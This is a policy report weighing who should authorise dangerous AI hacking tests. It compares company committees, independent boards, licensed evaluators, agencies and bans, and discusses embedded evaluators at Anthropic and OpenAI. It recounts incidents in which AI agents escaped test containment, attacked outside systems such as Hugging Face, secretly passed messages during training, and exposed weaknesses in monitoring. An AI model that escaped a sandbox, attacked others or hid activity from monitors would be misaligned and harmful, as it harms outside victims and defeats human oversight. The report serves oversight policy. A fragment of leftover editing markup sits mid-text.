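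Other states are investigating OpenAI. Fifteen states were demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the company's oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### Was there really no outside rule?

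After the attack on Hugging Face, some policy analysts claimed that no outside rule governed how labs isolate models during dangerous tests, when they must stop, or whether they must notify the people they harm. This is nearly right for US federal law, but it overlooks some duties in California and the EU:

| | US federal law | California's frontier AI law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
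| Isolation | No specific rule | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Protect the model's files from theft, including by the model itself |
| Stopping | No specific rule | No specific rule | Do not continue development if the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria |
| Notification | No general duty to report AI incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Report serious cybersecurity breaches to the authorities within five days |

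These duties are weaker than they look. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a plan could satisfy the law without covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The European rule on isolation is mainly about keeping the model's files from getting out, but OpenAI's agents attacked other systems while the model's files stayed on the company's own machines.

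California's reporting rule probably did not apply either. KQED explains that it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes such deception only when it happens in a test designed to produce it. KQED concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not have protected it. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe substantially more likely.

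The European deadline is the strongest counterexample, provided the research exemption does not apply and the breach is serious enough. The deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI, which disclosed the attack the day after realising it was responsible. But Google had known about Gemini's break-ins since July and confirmed them only in September.

None of the three requires a lab to tell the victim. Data breach laws usually place that duty on the company that holds the data, so Hugging Face would have to warn its customers, but OpenAI had no matching duty to warn Hugging Face. Even a strict duty to warn would not have helped during the attack, because a lab can't warn anyone about an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The rule would also have to require live monitoring of the test.

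## Who should authorise them

Today, the lab nearly always decides whether it may run a test of offensive hacking ability, and on what conditions. That decision could instead go to an independent review board, licensed outside evaluators, a government agency or a company committee with the power to stop tests. A law could also forbid the riskiest tests.

The best choice depends on the test. Suppose a lab makes three requests:

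- **Offline test.** The lab wants to test a model it already sells on published, patched flaws, using machines with no network connection.
- **Full-strength test.** The lab wants to run an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, against a simulated company network for several days.
- **Trained attacker.** The lab wants to train a model specifically to hack, then run it on current versions of a real browser and phone operating system, installed on the lab's own machines.

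### Why approval can't wait for release

Governments have mostly focused on what happens before a company releases a model. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026) calls this an enormous blind spot. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Labs use their best models internally before selling them, and the July attack came from inside a lab. She compares AI labs to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee the work as well as the products.

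Toner would start by having companies run their current pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model they have internally. In the longer run, the AI industry could borrow practices from other industries. Large banks have resident examiners, regulators with offices inside the bank. Biologists use graded levels of protection based on how risky a material is. Several industries also have rules for reporting incidents.

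Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, makes a similar argument about timing. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Hobbhahn says release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model will already cause harm in training or internal tests. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do the earlier testing. But the dates support it, because OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages in May, during ordinary training.

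Outsiders would learn from quarterly tests what labs have built, but the tests would not be any safer. The July attack happened during a test of OpenAI's best internal models, so requiring only more such tests would create more chances for an accident. Graded levels of protection would help more because they would set conditions for running the tests.

METR has already tried regular outside assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models on a schedule independent of model releases. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR's job was to assess risk, not to approve tests.

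### Leaving it to the company

The lab knows its model and its sandbox better than anyone else. Its staff can stop a run within minutes, and they don't have to show secret material to outsiders.

Some of the best arguments for letting companies decide are arguments against the alternatives. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on that company's safety rules, objects to letting any lab judge its own safety arguments. It then concedes as a "fair retort" that a government making the judgment instead would gain an arbitrary veto over releases and could use it as leverage. The essay finds no solution and asks for more concrete rules until someone finds a process that people can trust.

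A lab also has too little incentive to avoid accidents, because other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose a test is worth 7 units to the lab and an accident would cost outsiders 200. If the lab had to pay for all the damage, it would gain from running the test only if the chance of an accident was below 3.5% (7/200). If it expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would gain at any chance below 35%.

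The same lab may also run too few useful tests, because software makers and their customers receive much of the benefit when a test reveals a flaw. Requiring approval doesn't solve this problem, because it can only stop tests the lab would otherwise have run.

### A committee with power to stop a test

A company committee would take the decision away from the team that wants the score. Anthropic already has something like this for major advances in capability. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists those who could say no: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members. But it concludes that the system depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes.

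Senior committees are also too slow to handle an alert in the middle of the night. They should set the conditions in advance and let several people stop a test without asking anyone. Suppose three people monitor a test, each misses 30% of dangerous events, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop the test, a dangerous event will go unstopped 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each also stops 5% of safe tests by mistake, about 14% of safe tests will end early.

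Many people should each be able to stop a hacking test, but starting or restarting one should need more than one person's approval. If someone stops a safe run, the lab loses mainly time and computing power, and it can restart the run. The opposite reasoning applies to publishing an exploit, where one person's mistake is permanent.

Even with a committee, the decision is still made by people who work for the company or answer to it. Outsiders may never hear about a test the committee should have refused, and victims would still have to sue to recover their losses.

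### An independent review board

A board from outside the lab would have less reason to favour it. The board could include security researchers, people who respond to real break-ins, and representatives of companies that an escaped agent might attack. Anthropic may already be moving towards involving such a company. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early discussions with several more possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. A company that has already been attacked has good reason to ask hard questions about containment, although Hugging Face also has labs among its customers.

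Speed is a bigger difficulty. The US review body for pathogen research normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first concluding that the model might be Critical. A board could save time by approving a particular sandbox and monitoring system for models up to a stated level of ability, instead of approving every run. The lab could then run as many tests as it liked within those limits, but would need new approval to use a much stronger model, open an internet connection or restart after a serious alert.

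The board could also require labs to insure against harm to outsiders. In the example above, an insurer that estimated a 5% chance of an accident would charge at least 10 units, more than the test is worth to the lab. The lab would then have to improve its containment or give up the test. But insurers have few past accidents to estimate the risk from, so early prices would be little better than guesses.

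### How much outside evaluators need to see

Outside evaluators could authorise tests as well as run them, but only if they know enough about what they are approving. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
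|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect everything and train the model further, with comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

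Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with usage limits.

Giving evaluators more access increases security risk. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it for a real attack, and outsiders may find it easier to steal from the evaluator than from the lab. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

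*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it. Google supported the work, and labs have an interest in keeping access narrow, but limiting access in this way is also ordinary security practice.

Someone who authorises a test needs different information from someone who measures a model. The authoriser has to know how the sandbox works, what earlier alerts revealed and who can stop the run. None of that requires a copy of the model, so an authoriser could have full access to the plans and logs but not to the model's parameters. This would remove much of the risk of theft.

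### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI has supported outside testing since GPT-4, and outside tests of GPT-5 covered offensive hacking. After the July attack, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside testers much deeper access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

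That month, the research organisation GovAI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also wanted evaluators to have a clear way to escalate their concerns.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

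A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give more of the terms:

| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
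|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Its own assessments, minus narrow categories such as customer data and model design |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
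| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these organisations has announced that it can stop a test. Amodei has pledged that embedded evaluators will check safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full report. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they do not include approving hacking tests.

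text's source title, if any; there is none.
- Tone: it remains a neutral reference report.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

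Two of OpenAI's conditions could hide the kind of failure that occurred in July. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues had ignored an alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, though it could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the research model behind most of the July attack was one of those.

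Redactions can be a problem at Anthropic too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how much was missing.

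### Are the evaluators independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks many of these METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

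The most serious objection is about authority. A lab can end a voluntary arrangement with evaluators over an awkward report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners for one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because labs grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence against the claim that METR is too close to be critical. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The disagreement was fairly mild, and it doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted to halt a valuable project.

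METR also has more money than it used to. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after testing it for three weeks. But approving every dangerous test at several labs would take far more people.

### Licensed evaluators and the bills in Congress

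Licensing could give evaluators the authority they lack. A law could require labs to admit a licensed evaluator before certain tests, and only the government could withdraw the licence. Labs could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators, so that labs couldn't choose lenient ones. An evaluator who carelessly approved a dangerous set-up could lose the licence or share the cost of an accident.

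Licensing can exclude good critics. If only large firms could afford the insurance and handle the paperwork, researchers like the Princeton team might lose access. A licence should therefore be required to approve tests, but not to study models or criticise the results.

Anthropic has proposed a lighter system in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and to block a model the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that wording.

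The court standard is a poor fit for hacking tests. A test with a 5% chance of harming another company is worth stopping, but few judges would call that risk an imminent catastrophe. The standard is also meant for deciding whether to block a model, whereas the lab may only need to fix the sandbox and restart the test.

### A government agency

Elected governments have the best claim to decide what risks a company may impose on the public. A government agency could demand records, impose penalties and keep secrets, and a lab that disliked its decisions could not end the relationship. Britain's AISI has shown that a public body can employ people who understand these tests.

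But AISI also ran a test that targeted outsiders. An agency that runs tests should not also approve them, and neither should a lab. Intelligence agencies have a separate conflict of interest because they may want to keep the flaws a test uncovers for their own use.

A government can also misuse the power to approve. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 came without a public standard, and the government has still not published its testing framework. To avoid repeating this, an agency would need to publish its criteria, allow appeals and decide by a deadline. If it missed the deadline, a full-strength test in an approved sandbox could go ahead, but a trained attacker should still need explicit approval.

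Government approval should not exempt a lab from paying for an accident. Otherwise the lab would have less reason to be careful after receiving its permit, and victims could bear the loss from an official's mistake.

### Banning the riskiest tests

A ban is fast, reveals no secrets to reviewers, and avoids the question of whom to trust with each decision. The US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research is a precedent from biology. In the forum discussion of an AI equivalent, one participant wanted developers not to train models to find zero-days.

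Zhuo and colleagues, who want developers to train attacking agents for defence, would object to a ban. A ban might set defence back less than they fear, since Opus 5 became good at finding flaws without such training. For the same reason, though, it would not stop hacking ability from improving.

The ban would need at least one exception, for a developer that retrains a private copy of an open-weight model before releasing the original, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

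The case is stronger for a complete ban on using a full-strength model on live systems without the owners' consent. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company for a harder test built from serious, unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier lab dismissed the problem and said its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". If that meant probing other people's computers, no company committee or outside board should be able to approve it.

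### How the schemes compare

No scheme does well on everything:

| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Secrecy | Public legitimacy | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Highest | Severe | Minutes | Few people know | Low | Often the victims |
| Company committee | High | Strong | Hours or days | Few people know | Low | Often the victims |
| Independent board | Depends on its members | Low if no lab controls its funding | Weeks, but less for an approved set-up | More people to trust | Fairly high | The lab's insurer, if the board requires insurance |
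| Licensed evaluators | High with good access | Low if labs can't choose them | Days if already on site | More organisations to protect | Moderate | The lab, and perhaps the evaluator |
| Government agency | Varies | Political and intelligence interests | Weeks | Strong, but open to abuse | High if its criteria are public | The lab, unless a permit protects it |
| Ban | Needed only to write the rule | Low | Immediate | No case files to protect | High if a legislature passes it | A lab that breaks it |

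The three requests would probably turn out like this:

| Who decides | Offline test | Full-strength test | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Runs | Runs | Runs if the company expects to benefit |
| Company committee | Runs under a standing approval | Runs if staff can stop it | Probably runs with extra security |
| Independent board | Needs no separate review | Runs in an approved sandbox | Runs only if a general model can't do the job |
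| Licensed evaluators | Occasional checks | Runs after they inspect the sandbox | Runs only if they can supervise it throughout |
| Government agency | Needs no permit | Runs under a permit | Needs an explicit permit and a plan for reporting flaws |
| Ban | Runs | Runs | Forbidden, except before an open-weight release |

Everyone would allow the offline test, so a board review would waste time. But someone must check that the machines are offline, as the incidents at Irregular showed. A technician can do this before each run without knowing much about AI.

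The schemes differ more over what happens after an alert than over whether to allow the full-strength test. A company deciding alone can restart a test as soon as it has fixed the flaw, as OpenAI did on 7 July. An independent board or a licensed evaluator with power over restarts could have delayed the restart until it learned why the agents had attacked the package service.

A company committee with outside evaluators on site would be a sensible arrangement for these tests. The committee knows enough to set the conditions, and the evaluators could stop a run or block a restart without waiting for a distant agency. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI could take on this role, but would need more staff and a legal right to stay when the company wants them to leave.

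The schemes differ most over the trained attacker. A company might approve it because the model could find valuable flaws before a rival's model does. A board would ask whether an ordinary model could find the same flaws, and an agency might be tempted to keep some of them secret. Because the work creates a more dangerous model and may affect everyone who uses the software, neither the lab nor an evaluator it has chosen should have the final say. The lab should have to convince an independent board that an ordinary model would not be enough, and then get a public agency's permission. The permit should require the lab to report every new flaw to the software's maker and pay for any harm to outsiders.
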